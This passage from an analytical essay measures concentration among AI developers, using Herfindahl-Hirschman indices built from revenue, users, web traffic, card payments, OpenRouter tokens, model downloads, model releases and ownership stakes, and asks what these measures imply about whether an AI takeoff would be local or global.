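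| Date or period | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic's share of the two | Two-firm HHI (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025, run-rate | 1 | 5.5 | 15% | 7,400 |
| Start of 2026, run-rate | 9 | 21 | 30% | 5,800 |
| August 2026, run-rate | 65 | 40 | 62% | 5,280 |
| Second quarter of 2026, revenue | 11.5 | 6.7 | 63% | 5,350 |
| Third quarter of 2026, revenue | 17 | 10 | 63% | 5,340 |
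| End of October 2026, run-rate | 81 | 50 | 62% | 5,280 |

Between January and August, the smaller company overtook the larger one and gained a wide lead, but the HHI fell by only about 520 points. For two firms, the HHI equals 5,000 plus half the square of the gap between their shares, regardless of which firm is ahead. The gap was 40 percentage points in January and 24 in August, so the index reflected a somewhat more equal market but did not reflect the change of leader.

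Anthropic's revenue run-rate probably caught up with OpenAI's around the end of March, when the two totaled about $55 billion. Anthropic's had more than tripled in three months, to at least $27 billion. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take such calculations literally. Quarterly revenue is firmer evidence, and Anthropic's exceeded OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

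This was earlier than the trend had suggested. Epoch AI had fitted exponential curves to the two companies' revenue, with OpenAI's growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and projected that they would cross in August 2026 at about $43 billion. The 90 percent interval ran from February 2026 to April 2027. There was also weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year since July 2025, which would have moved the crossing to December, but its growth accelerated instead.

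OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have grown at about the same rate since the summer. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's rose 48 percent, after more than doubling in each of the previous two quarters. The two-firm index was therefore almost unchanged from the second quarter. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, Rijo reports.

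The latest run-rates come from different dates. Anthropic's was $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, and The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that it was roughly the same two months earlier, so $50 billion is a reasonable figure for October too. Matching the dates matters because the companies are growing so fast. Comparing Anthropic's October figure with OpenAI's August figure would give Anthropic a 67 percent share and an index of about 5,570.

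The two companies may also calculate their run-rates differently. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and the latest month of subscriptions by 12, according to a definition that Willison (2026) quotes from Reuters Breakingviews. OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Forlini (2026).

Reuters' sources expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. If it does and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, the index will rise to about 5,560. That would still be lower than in January, when OpenAI's lead was larger than Anthropic's would be.

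### Gross and net cloud sales

Part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from accounting. Both companies sell models through cloud providers, which keep some of the money. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service this way. Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

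In September 2026, news outlets reported a revenue run-rate of about $70 billion for OpenAI. The company had prepared that figure to show investors what its revenue would be under Anthropic's method of calculating it. OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion, and the gap between the two figures became public in October.

Either of two adjustments makes the companies' revenue figures comparable. The simpler one is to use $70 billion for OpenAI, and the other is to subtract the cloud providers' cut from Anthropic's revenue. Reuters found that the providers take about 16 percent of sales made through them, and that those sales were half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If they are still half, the cut is about 8 percent of total revenue, which reduces Anthropic's figure from $81 billion to about $75 billion.

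| Accounting basis | Anthropic ($ billion) | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic's share of the two | Two-firm HHI (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports | 81 | 50 | 62% | 5,280 |
| Both gross | 81 | 70 | 54% | 5,030 |
| Both net | 75 | 50 | 60% | 5,190 |

The two corrections differ because OpenAI's partners apparently keep about $20 billion a year of what customers pay, compared with about $6 billion for Anthropic's. Gross revenue better measures demand for a company's models. Net revenue is closer to what the company can spend on chips, so it seems more useful for thinking about takeoff.

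Anthropic is ahead on either basis. It also still leads in the second quarter after the correction, since adding 40 percent to OpenAI's revenue for that quarter would bring it to $9.4 billion, well below Anthropic's $11.5 billion. On a gross basis, though, OpenAI would probably still have been ahead at the end of March.

### Google and the rest of the industry

An index calculated from only two firms can't be lower than 5,000, so most of its value comes from excluding all other firms. Exponential View, a research group cited by You and Bye, estimates that the generative AI industry had a revenue run-rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting. With that denominator, Anthropic's August share is 37 percent and OpenAI's is 23 percent, and the squares of these shares add up to about 1,900.

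The remaining 40 percent of the industry adds at most about 820 points if no company in it earns more than OpenAI, which would bring the HHI to at most about 2,720. The figure for total industry revenue is also uncertain, and it dates from about two months before the companies' figures. If the market is closer to $200 billion, as You and Bye also suggest, the two companies' contribution would fall to about 1,460.

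The makeup of the residual depends largely on Google. You and Bye note that every other dedicated model developer, including the Chinese labs, France's Mistral and xAI before SpaceX bought it, had a run-rate below $1 billion at its latest count in late 2025 or 2026. Google is not a dedicated model developer, and its parent company, Alphabet, does not report revenue from its Gemini models separately. Some of that revenue is included in cloud sales and some in subscriptions that also cover other services. Gemini also generates answers in Google's search engine, and it is hard to estimate how much search advertising revenue Google would lose without it.

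Some of Google's cloud revenue also depends on a competitor's models. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic owes the three at least $269 billion for compute. Faster growth at Google Cloud could come from demand for Gemini, demand for Anthropic's Claude models, or Anthropic's own demand for chips.

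This gap in the data could greatly affect the index. If Google earned $20 billion a year from its models, the three-firm HHI for the end of October would be about 4,150. If it earned $50 billion, as much as OpenAI, the HHI would be about 3,530. Both values are far below the two-firm HHI of 5,280, and public accounts don't show which is closer to correct.

### A reported fall in concentration since 2023

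Du's paper contains a longer series, which shows concentration falling by more than half.

| Quarter | HHI according to Du | Effective number (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

According to Du, OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent over the same three years, and the combined share of the four largest companies fell from about 95 to 81 percent. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. OpenAI's decline alone would have lowered the index by about 3,070 points, since 65² is 4,225 and 34² is 1,156. The index fell by only 2,472 points because other companies' shares grew.

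These market shares are estimates, because Du had no data on how much each company sold. Du's data consist of the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, along with Epoch AI's records of models and 62 historical prices. Du acknowledges estimating the shares from proxies but does not identify the proxies.

DeepSeek's 13 percent cannot be a share of revenue if You and Bye are right. With a run-rate below $1 billion, DeepSeek would have had at most about 3 percent of the revenue at the start of 2026, even if it, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies in the market. The 13 percent may be a share of something else, such as usage on a particular platform. DeepSeek's low prices would make its share of tokens much larger than its share of revenue.

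The direction of Du's series is more believable than its exact values. OpenAI did lose its dominance, and the two-firm revenue index also fell, from about 7,400 at the start of 2025 to 5,800 a year later. But that comparison starts in 2025, after most of the decline in Du's series.

Du's paper calls values of 2,290 and 2,086 "moderately concentrated" because it uses the old threshold of 2,500. Under the 2023 guidelines, which American agencies were using in 2026, every value in the series is highly concentrated. Concentration may well have fallen, but the newer classification weakens Du's argument that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust intervention has become less urgent.

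### Revenue as evidence about takeoff

Revenue matters for takeoff mainly because it pays for compute, which helps produce better models, which in turn bring in more revenue. According to EconoTimes, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of them for computing capacity, is due within twelve months of September 30, 2026, compared with a revenue run-rate of $81 billion. Some of the contracts require payment even for capacity Anthropic doesn't use, so it needs to sustain its revenue.

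But developers can also pay for compute with investors' money or with profits from other businesses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's IPO filing, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. Forlini's source for OpenAI's finances put OpenAI's cash at $130 billion. The two companies therefore had about the same amount of cash despite very unequal revenue. In a more extreme case, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had less than $1 billion in run-rate revenue, yet at the end of 2025 it had 10 percent of the compute used by the five largest American developers.

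The events of 2026 are also evidence against a simple version of the feedback loop, in which whoever is ahead stays ahead. OpenAI started the year with more than twice Anthropic's revenue and, on Epoch AI's median estimates, almost one and a half times its compute. It lost the revenue lead within months, and Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue rose from 30 to 62 percent in about seven months. This is only one case, and a loop that ran mostly through AI research might favour the leader more.

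Revenue also trails capability, sometimes by years. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, but in 2022, which included ChatGPT's first month, it earned only $28 million. A year later its run-rate was $1 billion. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 revenue surge may have begun when coding agents reached a critical level, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They also expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have not yet adopted them. A rising revenue share can therefore reflect a lead that a developer gained some time ago and may already have lost.

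The industry's total revenue may be better evidence of how fast a takeoff will be than revenue shares are of whether it will be local. According to calculations by You and Bye, if revenue at the frontier kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call this extrapolation very naive and use it to argue that either growth will slow within that time or AI will transform the economy.

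Most seriously, revenue omits the work that models do inside the companies that build them. A developer earns no revenue from using its best model for its own research, and it may never release that model to customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Success would show up in revenue only after the improved models reached customers.

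Revenue shares could temporarily make the market look more evenly divided just as one developer makes its strongest attempt to pull ahead. Suppose Anthropic moved half of the chips that serve customers to research and lost half of its revenue as a result. Its revenue run-rate would fall from $81 billion to about $40 billion, below OpenAI's $50 billion, and the two-firm HHI would drop from 5,280 to about 5,060.

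## Users and tokens served

Most people who use AI models pay nothing for them, so counts of users, visits and tokens include a large part of everyday AI activity that revenue doesn't measure.

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Dividing each figure by their sum would give OpenAI 55 percent and Google 45 percent, for a two-firm HHI of about 5,040. Those percentages are not market shares, though. (The indices in this section are again the author's own calculations unless a source is named.)

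### Weekly users, monthly users and people who use both

A service normally has more monthly users than weekly ones, because someone who opens an app on one day a month is counted in the monthly total but in only about one of four weekly totals. Comparing Gemini's monthly users with OpenAI's weekly users therefore overstates Google's share. If 700 million people used the Gemini app in a typical week, OpenAI's share would be 63 percent and the index about 5,350. OpenAI's figure also covers all its products, while Alphabet's covers only the Gemini app.

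Multi-homing (one customer using several rival services) causes a worse problem. If half of the Gemini app's users also used ChatGPT, and we ignore the difference in periods, the two services would have 1.7 billion users between them, of whom OpenAI would reach 71 percent and Google 59 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, and their squares to about 8,440. If everybody used both services, the sum of the squares would be 20,000, twice the index's supposed maximum.

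OECD.AI's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts deduplicated visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, so a person who visits all three counts as one. This is a sensible way to measure how many people use chatbots, but it doesn't determine which company's market share should include that person. For a concentration index, it is better to count something that people divide among services, such as visits, tokens or dollars.

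Use of AI inside other products is even harder to count. Meta offers its assistant in apps that billions of people use, and Google puts AI answers above ordinary search results. It isn't obvious whether someone who reads one of those answers is a "user" of Gemini. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes a usage report that no longer compares AI used for search with search engines, for lack of a reliable way to do so.

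### An index of website visits

Similarweb, which estimates internet traffic, publishes the most complete market shares for chatbots, based on worldwide visits to their websites from all types of device. PPC Land's *ChatGPT drops to 52.7% as Claude triples its AI traffic share* (2026) gives the shares for May 26, 2026 and three earlier dates.

| | 12 months earlier | 6 months earlier | 3 months earlier | May 2026 |
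|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.4% | 65.2% | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| Gemini | 8.9% | 20.3% | 25.5% | 27.3% |
| Claude | 1.6% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek | 5.3% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Grok | 2.8% | 3.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| HHI (author's calculation) | 5,960 | 4,700 | 3,930 | 3,630 |
| Effective number | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Microsoft's Copilot and the search assistant Perplexity each have a share of 2 percent or less and add only a few points to the index. The index fell by about 2,330 points in a year but remained at twice the American threshold for high concentration.

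ChatGPT's visits stayed roughly flat while total visits grew, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). If ChatGPT's visits were exactly flat, the fall in its share from 76.4 to 52.7 percent means that total visits rose by 45 percent and visits to its rivals nearly tripled. Google gained most of the share that ChatGPT lost, helped by its ability to promote Gemini through Search, Android and its office software. The index fell because a large established company caught up, not because many small ones entered.

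The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) reported slightly different Similarweb shares, which imply a similar HHI of about 3,690. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT had already lost its majority, so whether one company still had more than half the market depended on the measure.

The main weakness of website visits as a measure is that they leave out apps. Similarweb counted 655 million unique monthly visitors to all generative AI websites in the year to May 2026, little more than half of the weekly users that OpenAI alone reported in September. Growth over the summer explains some of that gap, but much of OpenAI's audience probably doesn't use the website. The fastest-growing services also differ between apps and websites. In the United States, Meta AI and Claude had the fastest-growing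 apps, while Gemini's app grew more slowly than those of the other challengers. Meta AI isn't among the seven services in the web index.

Visits are also a poor measure of AI activity, because asking for a recipe and setting an agent to work for an afternoon each count as one visit. Estimates of total activity vary widely with the definition used. Similarweb's average of 9.5 billion monthly website visits is an eighth of the 76 billion monthly sessions in the report that Southern describes.

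### What 174 million consumers' cards show

Payment records avoid some of these problems and show how well a company retains its customers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, analysed 114 billion credit and debit card transactions made by 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. Each record includes the date, the amount, an anonymous consumer identifier and a description that shows whether the money went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. The researchers could therefore follow the same people as they subscribed, cancelled and switched. They left out free users and businesses.

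In April 2026, 2.9 percent of the consumers paid for at least one of the four companies' services. 2.4 percent paid for OpenAI's and 0.5 percent for Anthropic's. Nearly all of those who paid spent $30 a month or less. People under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people, and those earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely as those earning less than $50,000.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentages add up to 2.9 even without Google and xAI, which, rounding aside, again shows multi-homing. If those two companies' subscriptions were the whole market, OpenAI would have 83 percent of it and the HHI would be about 7,150. Including Google and xAI lowers the index. If those two together had as many subscriptions as Anthropic, split equally between them, it would be about 5,300. On either figure, this is one of the most concentrated distributions among frontier developers.

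One would expect OpenAI to have a lot of pricing power over these customers. Three patterns in the data point the other way:

- Only 20 to 45 percent of a provider's customers are still subscribed a year later, fewer than for many other subscription products. If the losses were even through the year, a provider would lose between 6 and 13 percent of its subscribers every month.
- Switching increases around major model releases.
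- Multi-homing is common but has declined as the services have come to do more of the same things.

Egan and colleagues interpret the decline in multi-homing as a sign that the services have become closer substitutes, rather than that customers are settling on one provider. They reason that a second subscription adds less when the first already does nearly everything.

To test this, the researchers built a structural model, a set of equations for how consumers choose and how companies set prices, and fitted it to the data. They had to distinguish between two reasons a person might subscribe to both ChatGPT and Claude. Each service may make the other more useful, in which case the companies help each other's sales, or the person may simply like AI a great deal, in which case the companies compete for the same customer. By following individuals over time, the researchers could separately estimate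 how much people like each service, how closely those tastes are correlated, and what a second subscription adds.

Researchers found that consumers differ greatly in how much they value AI but have much weaker preferences for a particular provider. People who value OpenAI's product tend to value Anthropic's too, and consumers are very sensitive to price. The researchers conclude that as the products become easier to substitute for one another, providers will be limited in what they can charge and consumers will keep a large part of the benefit. OpenAI's large share of subscribers is therefore a poor guide to its pricing power.

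This conclusion depends on the leading models staying similar in quality. If one provider reached a quality that its rivals could not match, consumers' sensitivity to quality would give it market power. That condition resembles a local takeoff, at least if the provider sold its best model. Many customers already leave their provider within a year, so a large part of the market could move to the leader quite quickly. User shares, like revenue shares, would then reflect its lead in quality.

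Egan and colleagues suggest that consumer subscriptions may be especially important for improving future models, because AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data. Having many consumers might therefore give developers an advantage, but it doesn't seem decisive, since OpenAI had far more consumer subscribers than Anthropic in 2026 and still lost its lead in revenue.

### The OpenRouter index

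Tokens measure the amount of text that models process, so an afternoon of agent work counts for far more than a request for a recipe. Developers don't publish comparable totals, and most analyses of token shares use data from OpenRouter, the multi-developer service that Du took prices from.

Akimitsu calculated an HHI of 1,149 for frontier-model use from OpenRouter's provider shares on July 20, 2026. This is again a lower bound. The largest provider had 19 percent of use, which contributes 361 points, and every other provider had less than 16 percent. Those smaller shares total 81 percent, so their squares must add up to less than 16 × 81, or 1,296. The true index was therefore between 1,149 and about 1,660, which is equivalent to between 6 and 9 equal-sized providers and below the threshold of 1,800.

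Chinese open-weight models made up about 66 percent of the activity, and American developers' models 33 percent. Calculating the HHI by country instead of by company would give about 5,450.

The platform's more recent figures look somewhat more concentrated. In the week beginning October 19, DeepSeek had 26.5 percent of text requests, according to OpenRouter. The next two developers had 20.1 and 18.5 percent, the Chinese company Z.ai had 10.7 and Anthropic had 5.5. Including the smaller developers, the HHI was about 1,630. This isn't clear evidence of a rise since July, because OpenRouter's market-share chart counts requests while its model ranking counts tokens, and the two measures can differ a lot.

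Another difficulty is that a model's developer may be undisclosed. Over thirty days in September and October, the model with the third-most tokens was "Space Bunny Alpha", whose developer OpenRouter listed only as "stealth". Companies sometimes test models under false names before release. Among the ten most-used models, DeepSeek's had 38 percent of the tokens and Space Bunny Alpha had 11 percent. If Space Bunny Alpha were a DeepSeek model, the HHI for those ten models would rise from 1,950 to 2,760.

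### Who uses a routing platform

OpenRouter's customers are an unusual group. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as mostly developers of apps and websites, disproportionately young and working at start-ups. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens in that study, and role-play for about 15 percent. More than half of the platform's use came from outside the United States, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

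A router is most useful to people who want to compare models or switch between them often. A company that has settled on Claude or GPT can avoid OpenRouter's fee of about 5 percent by connecting directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, or by buying access through its usual cloud provider. Conversations in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps don't pass through OpenRouter either. Much of the closed developers' business therefore happens outside the platform.

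OpenRouter is only one route to AI models, so its data leave out usage elsewhere. Microsoft said that its Azure AI Foundry service, which hosts models for businesses, processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025. Demirer and colleagues report that OpenRouter took most of that year to process a similar number. OpenRouter has since grown rapidly, and its ten most-used models processed about 440 trillion tokens in the thirty days to late October 2026. Even so, an index of its traffic may reflect its customers more than the world's use of AI.

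The platform's data favour developers whose customers like to shop around, and a large sample does not remove that bias. Aubakirova and colleagues are more confident in the data. They call the platform representative of worldwide use because of its size and the variety of its models and customers.

### How price changes token shares

Measuring market share by tokens gives cheap models more weight than measuring it by revenue. Suppose customers spend $100 on one developer's model, which costs $1 per million tokens, and $100 on another's, which costs 10 cents per million. They get 100 million tokens from the first and 1 billion from the second. The developers have equal revenue, so the HHI for revenue is 5,000. But the developer of the cheaper model has 91 percent of the tokens, so the HHI for tokens is about 8,350.

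Differences of this size are normal. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost roughly 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores on capability tests. If the Chinese models on OpenRouter cost a tenth as much as the American ones in July 2026, their 66 percent of activity would account for only about 17 percent of spending, assuming activity is measured in tokens. The real price gap could be larger or smaller, but Chinese developers would lead in both activity and spending only if American models cost less than twice as much as Chinese ones.

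A price cut can also raise a token share without bringing in much more revenue. Demirer and colleagues compared prices among companies that host the same open-weight model and estimated that a 1 percent lower price goes with about 1.1 percent more tokens. At that rate, halving the price would roughly double the tokens and leave revenue almost unchanged. Making a model free can sharply raise its token share while eliminating its revenue. A free version of a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax was the fourth most-used model on OpenRouter in one week of October 2026, after its tokens grew more than tenfold from the week before.

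Tokens may still be better than dollars for estimating how much computing the world devotes to each developer's models, since part of the price of a closed model is profit. But tokens aren't ideal even for this, because a large model needs much more computation per token than a small one, and models also differ in how they divide text into tokens and how much they write.

### Changing leaders and specialised uses

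Token shares move faster than any other quantity considered so far. Demirer and colleagues collected daily OpenRouter data for 2025 and found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. Anthropic reached 50 percent early on, and Google reached just over 40 percent by the middle of the year. xAI took a large share from both after it released a cheap coding model in August. The ten most-used models in December had about 60 percent of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February.

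Chinese models' share rose just as abruptly. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2 percent of weekly tokens in late 2024 and averaged 13 percent over the following year. Akimitsu's 66 percent figure came about eight months after that.

Concentration also depends on how broadly one defines the market. Demirer and colleagues calculated the HHI for separate uses, such as programming, health and marketing, and many fell between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation approached 8,000. The index for all uses together was much lower because different developers led in different fields. For example, if one developer handled all programming and another handled all translation, and the two uses were equal in size, each use would score 10,000 but the two combined would score 5,000. The division matters for takeoff because a developer that dominated only AI research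 might be more dangerous than one that led in translation, marketing and role-play combined.

New models often take tokens from the same company's old ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. A developer can therefore improve its best model considerably without gaining much share of tokens.

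The researchers also had Azure data on individual firms. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. But most firms with several models used one of them for more than 90 percent of their total use, which looks more like experimenting than dividing work among suppliers. These figures may also overstate how many firms used more than one developer. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so a firm with two models may well have had both from OpenAI.

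### Downloads of open-weight models

People can also download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where neither OpenRouter nor Azure can count the tokens. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, records the downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the site's internal logs to study 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face.

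Raw download counts are misleading because automated software repeatedly fetches some old models without anyone using them. The researchers therefore counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For their main trends, they also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

A study of model downloads found high concentration in 2021, with HHIs of about 3,000 for developers and 6,000 for countries. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads. Concentration then fell, most steeply from early 2024, as hobbyists and online communities published thousands of variants of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. It began to rise again in 2025, mainly because of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models together made up 14 percent of downloads of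 recent models.

Concentration was still low. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the shares of the ten leading developers give an HHI of about 460. Including the remaining developers could raise that to at most 570, equivalent to a market of around 18 equal-sized developers.

The developer with the largest share of downloads, 16.4 percent, was LM Studio's community account, which repackages other people's models to run on ordinary computers. Crediting those downloads to the companies that trained the original models would change the index, probably raising it if most of those downloads were of models from a few companies. Longpre and colleagues credit downloads both ways and regard both as valid. The original developer seems more relevant to takeoff, because repackaging a model doesn't require the ability to train it.

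These download figures are weak evidence about frontier developers. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the largest open-weight models had around a trillion. Many of the downloads were of image generators or text classifiers. A download also counts the same whether someone runs the model once or builds a business on it.

Longpre and colleagues nevertheless consider their filtered downloads a much more reliable measure of open-model use than OpenRouter's data, which they think over-represents models that are hard to get elsewhere. They may be right about hobbyists and researchers, but for companies that send billions of requests to a hosted model, token counts surely reflect actual use more closely than downloads do.

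### Winning tokens from behind the frontier

Most AI work doesn't require the best model. Demirer and colleagues matched OpenRouter's token counts to models' scores on an index that combines several capability tests. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7, but 90 percent of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less, and the token-weighted median score was 0.44. Programmers chose more capable models than average, and translators chose much weaker ones. So a developer can serve a large share of the world's tokens with a cheap model that is well behind the frontier.

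The low OpenRouter index is only weak evidence that a takeoff would be global. It shows that many developers can serve ordinary demand, but not that they could all build the next frontier model or keep up if one developer's research suddenly accelerated.

The same share of tokens also tends to bring an open-weight developer less revenue and less control over chips than it brings a closed one. Anyone with enough chips can offer an open-weight model, and by late 2025 at least ten companies were hosting each of 14 such models on OpenRouter. When another company runs a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek usually earns nothing from it and can't switch the chips to its own research. OpenAI and Anthropic have much more control over the chips that serve their customers.

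But open weights make one kind of local outcome harder. The commenter who objected to Barnett's scheme feared that a dominant developer would cut off everyone else's access to AI during a takeoff. A developer can cut off access to a closed model, but it can't take back weights others have already downloaded. Its former customers could switch to open-weight models within days, as OpenRouter's users do routinely. Those models trail the best closed ones by some months, so their protection would depend on how far the leader could advance in that time.

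## Who counts as one actor: companies, partners and countries

To calculate an HHI, one first has to decide which organisations are separate actors. The compute index of 2,220 treats Google DeepMind and Anthropic as rivals, but Google owns all of DeepMind and 13.4 percent of Anthropic. Counting Google and Anthropic as one actor would raise the index to about 3,220. Counting each country as one actor would raise it to 10,000, because all five developers have American parent companies. (Unless the text names a source, the indices in this section are the author's own calculations.)

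Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had to decide what counts as one organisation when they compiled *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, a data set of business ties. They write that there is no canonical definition. Some users of the data will want to keep Google DeepMind separate from Google Cloud, and others will want to group both under Google or its parent, Alphabet. In their own analysis, the researchers counted them all as Google.

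### Model releases by developer and by country

Counting by country instead of by developer makes an especially large difference for model releases. Akimitsu counted how many frontier models in a sample from Epoch AI's database came from each developer and each country. By developer, the HHI for 2025 was about 490, equivalent to about 20 equal-sized developers. By country, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026.

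Akimitsu calls the 2026 figure provisional. It covers the year only through July and is based on 23 models, compared with 164 in 2025. With 23 models, the index can equal 5,539 only if three countries produced 16, 6 and 1 of them. If one of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would have been about 5,200. If two had, it would have been about 4,930.

The last complete year, 2025, is a better guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American organisations 68. That gives an HHI of between 4,040 and 4,150, depending on how the remaining 17 were spread across other countries. So concentration by country rose after 2023, but by about 1,100 points over two full years, not by nearly 2,600.

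Counting releases also gives a model that barely qualifies for the sample the same weight as the best model in the world. Many of the 164 models released in a year, about three a week, must have been some way behind the leaders. A company that releases often gets a larger share than one that releases a single, better model.

A worse problem for studying takeoff is that an index based on model releases omits developers that keep their models internal. Suppose five developers release four models each, which gives an HHI of 2,000. If the strongest developer then stops releasing models and keeps its best one for its own research, the index rises to 2,500 but no longer includes the developer most likely to pull ahead.

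| Quantity | HHI by developer | HHI by country | Leading country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model releases, 2025 | about 490 | 4,040–4,150 | China, 48% |
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | at least 1,149 | about 5,450 | China, 66% |
| Compute of five developers, December 2025 | about 2,220 | 10,000 | United States, 100% |

All three country indices are high, but no single country leads on all three measures. The compute figure also reflects Epoch AI's decision to start with American developers. Adding all the AI compute that Chinese companies own would leave the United States with 88 percent and lower the index to about 7,960. China's developers released more models than America's and served more of OpenRouter's customers with a small fraction of the computing power. Someone who expects compute to decide a takeoff will see the United States far ahead in these data, even though the two countries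 are almost level in releases.

### Who owns OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers had ties to large technology companies before the current boom in revenue. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, listed Microsoft as OpenAI's big-tech investor, and Alphabet, Salesforce and Zoom as Anthropic's. The list did not include Amazon, which announced its first investment in Anthropic, of up to $4 billion, later in the month the paper was published.

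Amazon now owns more of Anthropic than Google does. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its final prospectus listed Amazon's stake as 14.6 percent and Google's as 13.4 percent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares under certain conditions. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6 percent.

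EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that Amazon's and Google's shares carry the same economic rights as ordinary ones but generally no votes, while a company organised by Anthropic's founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the voting power. Shares that Amazon or Google sells become voting shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The buyer gets those votes, and the founders still have a majority.

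Microsoft's position at OpenAI is similar. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27 percent, slightly more than the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent, but the foundation appoints the board. The 27 percent figure is less certain than the Anthropic figures, which come from a prospectus.

Votes are only one way to influence a company. In January 2025 the staff of the FTC published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, rights to a share of revenue, and certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The investors could also learn sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. The staff were concerned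 that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and for their competitors to obtain computing power and skilled staff.

Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as chair of the FTC, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic's prospectus supports her, warning that its cloud suppliers might put their own computing needs, or those of other customers, including Anthropic's competitors, ahead of Anthropic's. It adds that selling through the cloud companies' marketplaces lets those companies see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. The marketplaces brought in 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

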